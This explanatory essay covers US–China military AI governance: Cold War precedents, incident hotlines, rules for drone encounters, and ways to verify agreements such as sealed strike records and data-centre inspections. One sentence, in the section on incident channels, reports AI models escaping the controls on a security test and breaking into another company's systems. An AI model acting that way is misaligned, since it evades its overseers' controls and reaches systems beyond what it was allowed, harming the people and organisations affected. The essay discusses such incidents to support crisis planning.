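In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. The Soviet Union shared the worry and was especially afraid of a nuclear-armed West Germany. For years an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews blocked agreement, because Moscow saw it as a way to give the Germans access to the bomb. Washington abandoned the plan, and the Soviet Union in practice tolerated American nuclear weapons in Western Europe as long as Americans controlled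 them.

The two governments, joint chairs of the disarmament talks in Geneva, submitted identical drafts in August 1967. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it, and filled it in the following January. Other governments won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, more help with civilian nuclear technology and a 25-year term instead of an unlimited one. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

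The Non-Proliferation Treaty was openly unequal. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, and the rest had to do without. France and China stayed outside until 1992, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Yet nearly every other state joined, and far fewer countries have the bomb than Kennedy feared. A country that gave up the right to build a bomb gained the assurance that most of its neighbours had done the same. Many also had the protection of a superpower, and some gave up weapons plans under American pressure.

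American and Soviet negotiators agreed because the treaty mainly restricted third parties. Washington and Beijing have a similar interest in keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals, which Bessent gave as the aim of their 2026 talks. But a nuclear test was easy to identify, and only governments could build a bomb. David Edelman, who takes part in a long-running unofficial US–China dialogue, points out that no state has a monopoly on AI because companies and universities developed it. A joint draft therefore could not separate those who have the technology from those who do not.

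Poorer states might also object to a second treaty of this kind. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman 2026), Edelman tells his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass that some feel they are "receivers, not givers" of AI rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by AI Safety in China, argues that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. She adds that China would not accept being brought into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

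### Whose interests do the rules serve?

Critics are largely right that each power proposes rules that suit itself. The American declaration favours countries with large testing organisations and leaves them free to build what they like. China's principles would discourage the leading power from using its advantage, while its definition of unacceptable weapons covers almost nothing that an army would want. Smaller states ask for limits on weapons that many of them could not build, and for help in acquiring the technology.

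Rules that serve the countries that wrote them can still be valuable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty favored the nuclear powers that drafted it, yet nearly every government joined because countries without the bomb also gained from it. A country is also likely to obey a rule that it wrote to suit itself.

Major powers also seem more willing to support a rival's proposal when it doesn't concern military affairs. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, which the General Assembly adopted in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which the Assembly adopted that July. Both resolutions covered only civilian uses.

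Nixon renounced weapons that the United States already had, whereas the recent declaration and Chinese papers do not commit Washington or Beijing to retire any system. To persuade Beijing that its directive restrains American forces, Washington could publish how many weapons the senior reviewers have examined and how many they have rejected or sent back. China could reply by publishing the rules its commanders must follow.

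## What can rivals do without a treaty?

Without signing a treaty or giving anything up, Washington and Beijing could publish more about how they control their own weapons. Voluntary steps like this are called confidence-building measures, and they lower the chance that one side misreads the other. Other examples are hotlines, advance notice of exercises and rules for ships that meet at sea.

Rivals who refuse arms control may still accept such measures because doing so requires them to give up little. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, a War on the Rocks analysis, that the AI incident channel the United States and China agreed to create in September would not slow either country's development of AI or change the balance between them. A treaty limiting military AI would require much more of both. Neither government knows how valuable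 the technology will be, so neither wants to cap it. Cheating would be hard to detect, and checking for it could expose secrets.

Chinese state media make a similar distinction. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* warns that Washington could use the language of arms control to lock in its lead, but also proposes cooperation on reporting incidents.

In the games described earlier, a hotline does not change what a state gains by racing alone, so it cannot solve a Prisoner's Dilemma. It can help in a Stag Hunt, where each side would hold back if it knew the other would too.

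### What the Cold War measures did

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, cables between Washington and Moscow routinely took several hours, according to China-US Focus. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles on the radio, partly to save time. The two governments agreed on a direct teleprinter link eight months later and opened it in August 1963. Each side typed in its own language, which gave translators time and kept leaders from reacting to a tone of voice.

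The hotline had its first serious test in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to the ship's aid, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria.

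In the next Arab–Israeli war, in October 1973, Leonid Brezhnev complained over the hotline that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The following night Moscow suggested in a letter that it might send troops on its own, and the United States put its forces around the world, including nuclear forces, on higher alert. The hotline had let leaders explain an ambiguous move in 1967, but it could not settle a real conflict of interests.

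The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for American and Soviet captains. Their warships had been shadowing each other so closely that in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement forbids crews to simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Ships watching a formation must keep clear of it, and captains must announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals. The two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build or where they could sail.

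Dangerous encounters continued after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones in the Black Sea, but nobody fired. *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, refers cautiously to the agreement's "perceived success".

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. The centres mostly handle routine messages, such as notices of missile launches, so the line is in use even when relations are bad. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. The system has worked even during the war in Ukraine. In November 2024 Russia used it to give the United States about half an hour's notice before firing a new type of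 missile at Dnipro. American satellites would have seen the launch anyway, but the notice made it harder to mistake for the start of a nuclear attack.

The fourth measure was less successful. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states promised to announce large military manoeuvres. They strengthened these promises several times, most recently in the Vienna Document of 2011, which requires them to exchange data on their forces every year and accept inspections, and gives them the right to ask about unusual troop movements. Ukraine used this right in February 2022, when Russian troops were massing on its border, and Russia gave no explanation within the required 48 hours. Russia invaded later that month, and in 2023 it announced it would stop sharing the data.

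Lonergan accepts that confidence-building measures are easy to abandon and unlikely to deter an attack, but adds that a state gives early warning when it breaks an agreed pattern, as Russia did by staying silent. Nobody can count the wars these measures prevented. They lasted longest where both sides feared the same accident, and the Vienna Document failed because Russia had chosen war.

### Choosing what to govern first

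Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue (talks between experts who do not represent their governments) on AI and national security. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits the dialogue with helping to prepare the US–China government talks of May 2024. Horowitz and Scharre consider such dialogues low-risk because they commit nobody to anything, which also limits what they can achieve.

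In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, one of the dialogue's papers, Sisson considers where governments should start and divides an AI-powered crisis into four phases. A malfunction or a government's decision starts the crisis, a machine acts, the action causes harm, and the injured state responds. If that response also relies on AI, it may set off another round.

Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, compares three ways of ranking the possible causes. Governments could multiply the probability of each by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system might start a crisis, though the count would always be incomplete. Or they could begin with the systems closest to military use, which means predicting how fast technology will develop. She sees no basis for calling one method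 more effective than the others.

The choice of ranking method would affect what the two governments discussed first. Ranking by seriousness puts nuclear warning software at the top. Ranking by readiness favours uncrewed ships and aircraft, which armed forces already operate. Ranking by number of scenarios might favour cyber weapons, because they can reach so many targets.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, one of three members of the dialogue who replied, suggested dealing with mature systems first and monitoring the others, because an immature technology may suddenly enter service. Another, the former Pentagon policy chief Colin Kahl, added that software with military uses may also be in civilian networks, which makes limits on AI even harder to check. He therefore recommended measures that neither side would regret taking even if the other did little.

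Xiao (2025) replied that rebuilding basic trust was "the only viable path forward". She welcomed Sisson's ranking as a subject that experts could discuss without politics. But Washington and Moscow agreed on the Cold War hotline when they trusted each other very little, which counts against a strict reading of her argument. Her centre at Tsinghua, CISS, has since published a paper that argues for building trust through small practical steps instead of sweeping deals.

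### How each measure would work

Before a crisis, the two sides of an incident channel need to agree on who answers, what they report and how they prove that a message is genuine. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, would have them report unexpected behaviour by advanced models, serious cyber events and large failures affecting infrastructure. She suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies. These contacts would also need quick access to outside experts, because companies and universities know most about the technology while governments make the decisions.

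The events she has in mind took place in July 2026, when models belonging to the American company OpenAI escaped the controls on a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have suspected an attack by the American government.

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on 12 November that the United States and China were still developing a direct alert channel for serious incidents involving each other's AI models. It is unclear whether this would cover incidents involving a drone ship or an automated air defence. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University, has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The two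 armed forces could also add AI to their existing talks. Their working group on crisis communication first met on 2 and 3 November, though the Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*).

An incidents agreement for uncrewed ships and aircraft would set rules for their behaviour, as the 1972 agreement did for crews. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a rival cannot inspect a drone's program but can see how the drone moves. A rule such as "keep 500 metres from other navies' ships" would therefore be much easier to check than a rule about software. They also suggest that every drone could follow a "shoot-second" rule, firing only if someone fires at it. If all sides did this, no drone would start a fight unless its sensors mistook a flare or a warning shot for an attack.

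For peacetime encounters, such as the interception of an aircraft, Kahl would go further and require a person to authorise any use of weapons. China and the United States already have agreements from 1998 and 2014 on encounters between crewed ships and aircraft, but incidents have continued. Detailed work on rules for encounters involving drones is recent. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that the organisation funded, where one participant thought people had spent more hours on such rules that day than in all the time before.

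If states gave notice of tests and exercises, their rivals would know what they were about to see. Kahl proposes that each side announce peacetime exercises with drone swarms and afterwards share the safety lessons. Sun would add notice of new deployments and joint crisis simulations. Notice is useful for activity that rivals can see on radar or from space. When a state tests targeting software in a simulator, its rivals see nothing, so it probably would not announce the test.

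Shared testing standards would work more slowly. States could publish how they test military AI without revealing the results for any weapon, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of new weapons but does not publish them. Kahl suggests that states exchange documents about procedures but not code. The drawback is that a rival that adopts better tests will have more reliable weapons. A navy that meets the rival's drones every week has reason to want them to be reliable in peacetime, but not in a war.

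Rivals could use paint, lights or a radio signal to show that a vehicle is operating autonomously, much as fighter pilots tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. But observers cannot see autonomy as they can see a missile, so a navy could mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous, or the reverse, to deceive them. Many systems also switch between modes during a mission, and even trained operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own machines were doing. An outsider who trusts a misleading marking may be worse off than one who sees no marking.

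The last group of measures would bar autonomous systems from certain places or uses. States could keep them out of a demilitarised zone or away from airline routes. But the most dangerous places are often disputed, and a government that agreed to withdraw its drones from disputed waters might seem to weaken its claim to them.

Agreed limits on use avoid that problem. Sisson proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or important infrastructure. Kahl wants a pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command. This would forbid some attacks that Sisson's rule allows if a person orders them. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

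Horowitz and Scharre suggest a ban on uncrewed bombers and submarines that carry nuclear weapons and return to base. In 2021 they knew of no state that deployed one, so states would have given up little by agreeing to the ban. They also raise a serious objection to banning automatic nuclear retaliation. Without an automatic response, a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may feel less safe and may be quicker to launch on a doubtful warning.

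### An invented collision

Suppose two nuclear-armed rivals, countries A and B, patrol a disputed sea. Three uncrewed vessels from A are following a frigate from B. One of them turns across the frigate's path and rams it, killing four sailors. The vessel's software had mistaken the frigate for a false radar echo, but nobody knows this yet, including A's commanders, who lost contact with the vessel ten minutes before the collision.

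| Time after the collision | No channel | A channel and agreed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | A sends its other two vessels closer to find out what happened. The frigate's captain sees a second attack forming. | A's duty officer reports a lost link, says that headquarters knows of no order to ram, and promises to stop the other two vessels. |
| 30 minutes | The frigate fires on them. They return fire, as their rules allow. | The captain sees both vessels stop and holds fire. |
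| 2 hours | A announces a malfunction on television. In B, where footage of the burning frigate is spreading, this sounds like an excuse. | A offers help with the rescue. B asks for the vessel's records and gets no clear answer. |
| 6 hours | B considers striking the base that controls the vessels. A disperses its aircraft and puts missile crews on alert. | The two governments argue publicly about blame, compensation and who may recover the wreck. |

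A message through the channel helps because it contains a prediction that the captain can check within minutes, even though A's duty officer does not know the truth and so cannot tell B. This requires A to have a duty officer with authority to stop the vessels, and a second way to reach them if one link fails.

The delay could also help an attacker. If A had rammed the frigate on purpose, the message would have gained A about 15 minutes. A frigate can usually wait that long safely while two small boats approach, but a ship with missiles heading towards it cannot. Jiang also warns that an exchange of automated cyberattacks could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. An incident channel is therefore better suited to collisions at sea than to the fastest clashes between machines.

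### Would anyone answer, or believe the message?

Critics worry that talks can replace limits. Lonergan concedes that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself, and Horowitz and Scharre warn that a vague code of conduct could weaken the momentum for anything more specific. Negotiating even a small promise could take up much of a presidential term. The single sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024 took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*.

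During the Cold War, the hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in the same month that the two governments and London signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The superpowers signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before their first treaty limits on nuclear missiles. These measures evidently did not prevent treaties, though the timing does not prove that they led to them, since easier relations probably helped to produce both.

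Some people prefer talks because they bring no limits. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, from a Washington think tank, argues for talking without signing anything. Its example is Japan's departure from the 1922 naval treaty system, after which the other members found that they had planned their fleets around limits that no longer bound their rival. That is a reason to be careful about limits on weapons, but it hardly applies to an agreement on who answers a crisis hotline.

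Many Chinese officials have worried that rules making encounters safer might encourage the United States to patrol near China more often, and Beijing would rather have the patrols stop. A communication channel for AI incidents is easier for China to accept than rules for encounters, because a channel does not imply consent to where American ships sail.

A more practical problem is that a hotline may go unanswered just when it is needed, since Beijing has cut off contact when angry. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call (Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). China had suspended several military dialogues the year before, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

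*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. The risk reduction centres could serve as a model. Duty officers could exchange test messages every day and notices of exercises every week, so that answering would be part of their job and not require a political decision. China might still order its officers to stop, but it would have to break a routine to do so.

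Even a message that arrives may be forged or misunderstood. Kahl proposes that both sides agree on ways to verify text and voice messages and promise never to imitate each other's officials with AI. These measures would not prevent one side from misreading a genuine signal. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a simulation in the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute to reassure China, but the Chinese team thought the move left the carrier less exposed and better placed to attack.

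A lie is harder to guard against, because a state that had attacked on purpose could also report a malfunction. Suppose B initially puts the chance that the ramming was deliberate at 40 per cent. It expects A to send a prompt explanation 90 per cent of the time after an accident and 60 per cent after an attack. If A sends one, the probability of an attack falls only to (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 31 per cent.

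Now suppose that A would both explain the incident and stop its other vessels 90 per cent of the time after an accident, but only 10 per cent of the time after an attack. If B sees A do both, the probability that the incident was an attack falls to about 7 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a channel should carry promises that the other side can see being kept.

By the same arithmetic, having a channel can also be dangerous. If B expects an explanation and none comes, the probability that the incident was an attack rises from 40 to about 73 per cent. Without a channel, B could have inferred very little from A's silence. A government that left the line unanswered out of anger over something else, such as a politician's visit to Taiwan, could therefore make its own accident look like an attack.

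## Could anyone check that an agreement was being kept?

A frigate's captain can see whether a drone boat stops when its owner has promised it will, but cannot see whether a person or a program is aiming the boat's gun. Any agreement on human control would be hard to check for this reason.

Altmann (2024), a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the same drone can attack under remote control or on its own, and that only the software need differ. Armed forces would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive. Even if inspectors found nothing, the owner could upload a different version soon afterwards. Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an armed drone is unable to attack by itself.

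Armed forces have good reason to keep such software secret. A rival who read the target library of a radar-hunting munition, for example, would learn which of its own radars the munition could not find, and could disguise the others.

Inspectors looking for a secret nuclear programme can search for uranium enrichment plants, but making a weapon autonomous requires no such facility. Kallenborn (2025) writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball guns that pick their own targets. In 2021 a US government commission called limits on AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended research on ways to verify them.

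### Enough inspection, but not too much

Rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, although both would save money if they did. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) finds that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked. States refuse to allow this because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see how to attack the base they are visiting.

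The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring side would do better to attack or arm. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

Suppose, in a simplified version of their model with invented numbers, that a state has promised not to arm but could try in secret each year at a cost of 1. An attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, which would be worth 40, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 40 − 1, or 7. If the rival finds out, the state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 10. The rival finds out if the attempt succeeds, or if monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, which happens with probability *t*. The expected loss is therefore 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*), and cheating brings no net gain if *t* is at least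 62.5 per cent.

Suppose cheating becomes easier and succeeds 25 per cent of the time. The expected gain rises to 9, and monitoring must catch about 87 per cent of unfinished attempts. If any inspection that caught more than 70 per cent would also show the rival how to win a war, only the first agreement is possible.

Autonomous weapons would probably need even closer monitoring than this, because the model assumes that a rival learns at once when secret arming succeeds, whereas autonomous software could stay hidden until a battle.

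Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in history. Battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies could count them, so the naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because factories that built airliners could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its military stocks had dwindled, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

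In the 1990s, weapons inspectors in Iraq wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both hid his weapons programmes and organised his bodyguards. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes in 1996. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

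The evidence for the theory consists largely of what officials said at the time, and officials who dislike an agreement have a motive to exaggerate the risk of spying. Altmann notes that governments have sometimes opposed a treaty on the pretext that it could not be checked. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says that the details of checking matter only once both sides are open to a deal, and that today they probably are not.

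Autonomous weapons have most of the features that make it hard to verify an agreement without exposing military secrets. Armed forces can change them quickly, they resemble permitted weapons and civilian products, and they are kept on bases that hold many other secrets. Narrower checks can ease this problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed little else about it.

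Nuclear inspectors can measure neutrons and get a reading that experts on both sides accept, but nobody has built an equivalent sensor for software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that methods for working out what happens inside a neural network are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

### What inspectors could look at

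Inspectors who cannot read the software would have to rely on indirect evidence.

| What they could check | What it would reveal | How a state could evade the check |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and types of drones | The size of a force, and any banned models | Hide some, or add weapons to unarmed drones later |
| Communication links | Whether an operator could reach the weapon | Fit a radio that the software ignores |
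| Tests and exercises | Whether groups of drones react faster than operators could direct them | Test in simulators or in small groups |
| Sealed records of strikes | Who approved an attack, when, and what they saw | Use weapons without recorders, or have someone approve everything |
| Wreckage and sensor data after an incident | Whether the weapon could receive orders, and sometimes how it behaved | Add a self-destruct charge or encrypt the data |
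| Large computing sites | Whether a state is training or running very large models | Train small models elsewhere |

Inspectors could easily check a complete ban on armed drones, because bomb bays and attachment points for weapons are visible. Altmann would prefer such a ban but thinks it is too late, since about 40 countries had armed drones by 2024. He suggests that states at least exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, as European states once did for tanks. In a war like the one in Ukraine, nobody could count the drones one by one.

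Inspectors may learn more from watching tests than from examining parked drones. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann argued that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive trials under its own control, which a state would struggle to hide. Simulators have since made some of these trials unnecessary, and a country at war can test new software in battle. Large swarms are still hard to test in secret, so monitoring tests works best for these weapons, which rival navies and air forces fear most.

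### Sealed records of each strike

Gubrud and Altmann's main proposal is to check afterwards whether a person ordered each attack. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts who want autonomous weapons banned. The procedure would work as follows:

1. When an operator orders a strike, the control station records the video on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
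2. Software turns this record into a hash, a short string that would no longer match if anyone changed a single bit. Nobody can rebuild the record from it.
3. A "glass box", a recorder with a publicly known design, stores the hash with the time and sends both to a second glass box on the weapon.
4. The second box notes when the weapon fires. The order must come first.
5. Inspectors collect the hashes regularly. Months later, they ask the state for some of the original records, chosen at random or because an attack looked suspicious. If a record still produces the same hash, nobody has altered it.

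The state keeps the records, and inspectors see only a selection after the fighting has moved on. This is similar to one of Coe and Vaynman's proposed solutions, a neutral monitor that tells the parties only whether the others are complying. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

A hash can show that nobody changed a record later, but not that the record was genuine. A state could film a soldier pressing a button for a target that software had already selected, and Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave the command. The records would also look perfect if a soldier approved a target every few seconds, with little time to assess each one.

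They may also underestimate what a thief could learn from a stolen database of hashes, which they say would contain only gibberish. Each hash comes with a time, so the thief could see when and how often each control station attacked. Inspectors could reduce this risk by collecting the hashes less often.

The method was designed for a treaty that requires a human decision for every strike. The experts' September 2026 text would allow some autonomous attacks within limits, so the records would have to change. Before launching the radar hunter, for example, its crew could seal a record of the target library, search area and two-hour limit. Inspectors could later compare this record with the time and place of the strike. This would work even without a radio link, although a state could still record a much larger search area than it needed.

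*AI Verification*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes hashing the software itself. Inspectors would approve one version of a program, store its hash and later check whether a weapon still ran that version. Every update would need a new approval, so this suits a ship's air-defence system better than the small drones in Ukraine, whose software changes often.

Altmann expects inspectors to wait months, but probably not much more than a year, before asking for the original records. Over a long war, the records could reveal a pattern of illegal attacks, but they would arrive far too late to help two governments in a crisis.

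### Investigating after an incident

In March 2021 a United Nations report claimed that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology to do this. The dispute shows how hard it is to tell from an attack alone whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

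Kallenborn, a drone researcher at King's College London, suggests looking for several signs of autonomy. A reaction within a fraction of a second points to a machine. So do hundreds of drones that change course together when something unexpected happens, because few armed forces could coordinate that many pilots. If a recovered drone has no means of receiving commands, it very probably chose its own target. Flight logs, intercepted orders and training manuals could add to the evidence.

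Some of these clues are weaker than they look. Drones that follow a pre-programmed route can also arrive in large numbers, and a drone with a working radio may still have attacked autonomously. Kallenborn considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous, but this test would wrongly count mines and simple radar-seeking weapons as non-autonomous, since they need no AI.

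Forensic evidence can sometimes prove that a weapon was autonomous, but rarely that it was not. Investigators would also need access to the wreckage, which usually falls on territory that one of the two armies controls.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can count

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, let each side check the other's warhead numbers while protecting secrets. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side told the other how many warheads it had placed on each missile. Inspectors could then arrive at short notice, choose one missile and count its warheads, which the hosts could cover as long as the number remained visible. Every missile carried a unique identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites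 could watch.

Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) counted 35 Russian facilities, so American inspectors could visit about half of them each year if they never repeated a site. Under the previous treaty they had 28 inspections for about 70 sites. Even well-designed inspections need political support. New START inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

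The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel because many chemicals, like many drones, have both civilian and military uses. Its inspectors sort chemicals by their potential for misuse, visit declared sites, check them against trade and facility records, and test samples for traces of banned agents, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a surprise "challenge inspection". No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a government would be embarrassed to accuse another and find nothing.

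Chemical samples can reveal what a factory made last month, but a drone whose software was replaced overnight may show no trace of the old version. This makes a difference when inspectors can visit only some sites. Suppose a country has 100 drone bases, five of them hold illegal autonomous drones, and inspectors visit 20 at random. The probability that they miss all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32,

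so they have about a 68 per cent chance of visiting at least one violator.

If inspectors recognise the illegal software only half the time, each violating base has a 20 per cent chance of being visited but only a 10 per cent chance of being exposed. The probability of catching at least one falls to about 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Inspectors would then need to visit 74 bases for a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one, compared with 37 if they always recognised a breach.

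If the breach continues and the same odds apply independently each year, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 80 per cent over three years. But if a base hides its software in the same way every time, later visits may fail for the same reason as the first.

The arithmetic also assumes that the number of violators stays at five. Under New START, a secret increase would have meant moving extra warheads to many missiles, a slow process that satellites could detect. A government could install autonomous software on all 100 bases in one night, so even a perfect inspection in March would reveal little about the force that goes to war in April.

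### Large computing sites

Recent research on checking AI agreements has concentrated on data centres, because training the most advanced models takes a great many specialised chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND that has not been through peer review, describe six ways to check how a state uses them:

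- security features built into the chips, which could record what they do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, electricity use, to see whether it matches the declared work;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary spying.

Inspectors would first check whether the state was using its chips as it had declared, for example by repeating part of a model's training and comparing the results. They would then look for data centres or large collections of chips that the state had not declared. Both checks would need to work well, because a state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weaker one.

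Much of the equipment does not exist or has not been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues found a plausible response to each problem they identified, but they expect a determined state to get round the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress. The whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often stand in for missing technology. Such inspections would bring back Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because data centres contain commercial and military secrets.

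In the earlier paper *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the lead RAND researcher, Baker (2023), concluded that governments could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of checking compliance with AI treaties to levels that nuclear inspectors had managed before. Governments would need to prepare by developing secure ways to examine chips and setting up a partial inspection system that they could quickly expand.

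This research applies to models that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A program that recognises tanks in video can be far smaller, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Inspectors would therefore learn almost nothing from checks on data centres about whether a drone selects its own targets.

Inspectors could learn more from these methods about the large language models that armed forces use for analysis. A treaty could require developers to test such a model before releasing it widely, and inspectors could check that they had. It would be harder to check how an officer later uses the model, because a single use can take very little computing power. An analyst needed very little, for example, to write a false report about a Chinese ship with a chatbot, a case reported by CNN. Baker and colleagues think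 the chip features and data-intercepting devices might eventually allow checks on small uses of advanced models, but this part of their system is the furthest from being ready.

### Rules that need little checking

States have generally respected some arms agreements that have no inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers.

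Agreements without oversight are common. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent checks in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues regard agreements without oversight as fragile, but their count does not show that states break them more often. New START had some of the most thorough inspections ever agreed, but it ended without a successor.

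Inspectors cannot punish a state that breaks an agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority can force a state to comply, so states mostly rely on the threat of doing the same in return. For that threat to work, a rival has to notice a breach in time to respond. Agreements without inspectors tend to last when cheating brings little advantage or when a breach is obvious.

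The easiest military AI rules to check would be those that do not depend on whether a person or a program chose the target. States could agree never to use any drone against early-warning radars. If a drone hit such a radar, the victim would only need to establish whose it was. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a ban on nuclear-armed uncrewed bombers, which would also be easy to check because an aircraft's size and lack of a cockpit are hard to hide.

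An agreement could also require every armed drone above a certain size to carry a working radio receiver. Inspectors could check a few by opening them up. Finding a receiver would not prove that anyone used it, but the rule would discourage states from building weapons that nobody can recall, and it would close the gap that the American position leaves for weapons built without a link.

Broad rules are easier to check because they also forbid some things that states consider legitimate. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on all motor vehicles would have made armies easier to limit between the wars, but would have been too great a burden on civilians. Ukraine, which hit the Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in 2024, would probably object to a rule that protected such radars while Russia was attacking its cities.

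## Can arms competition become a shared gain?

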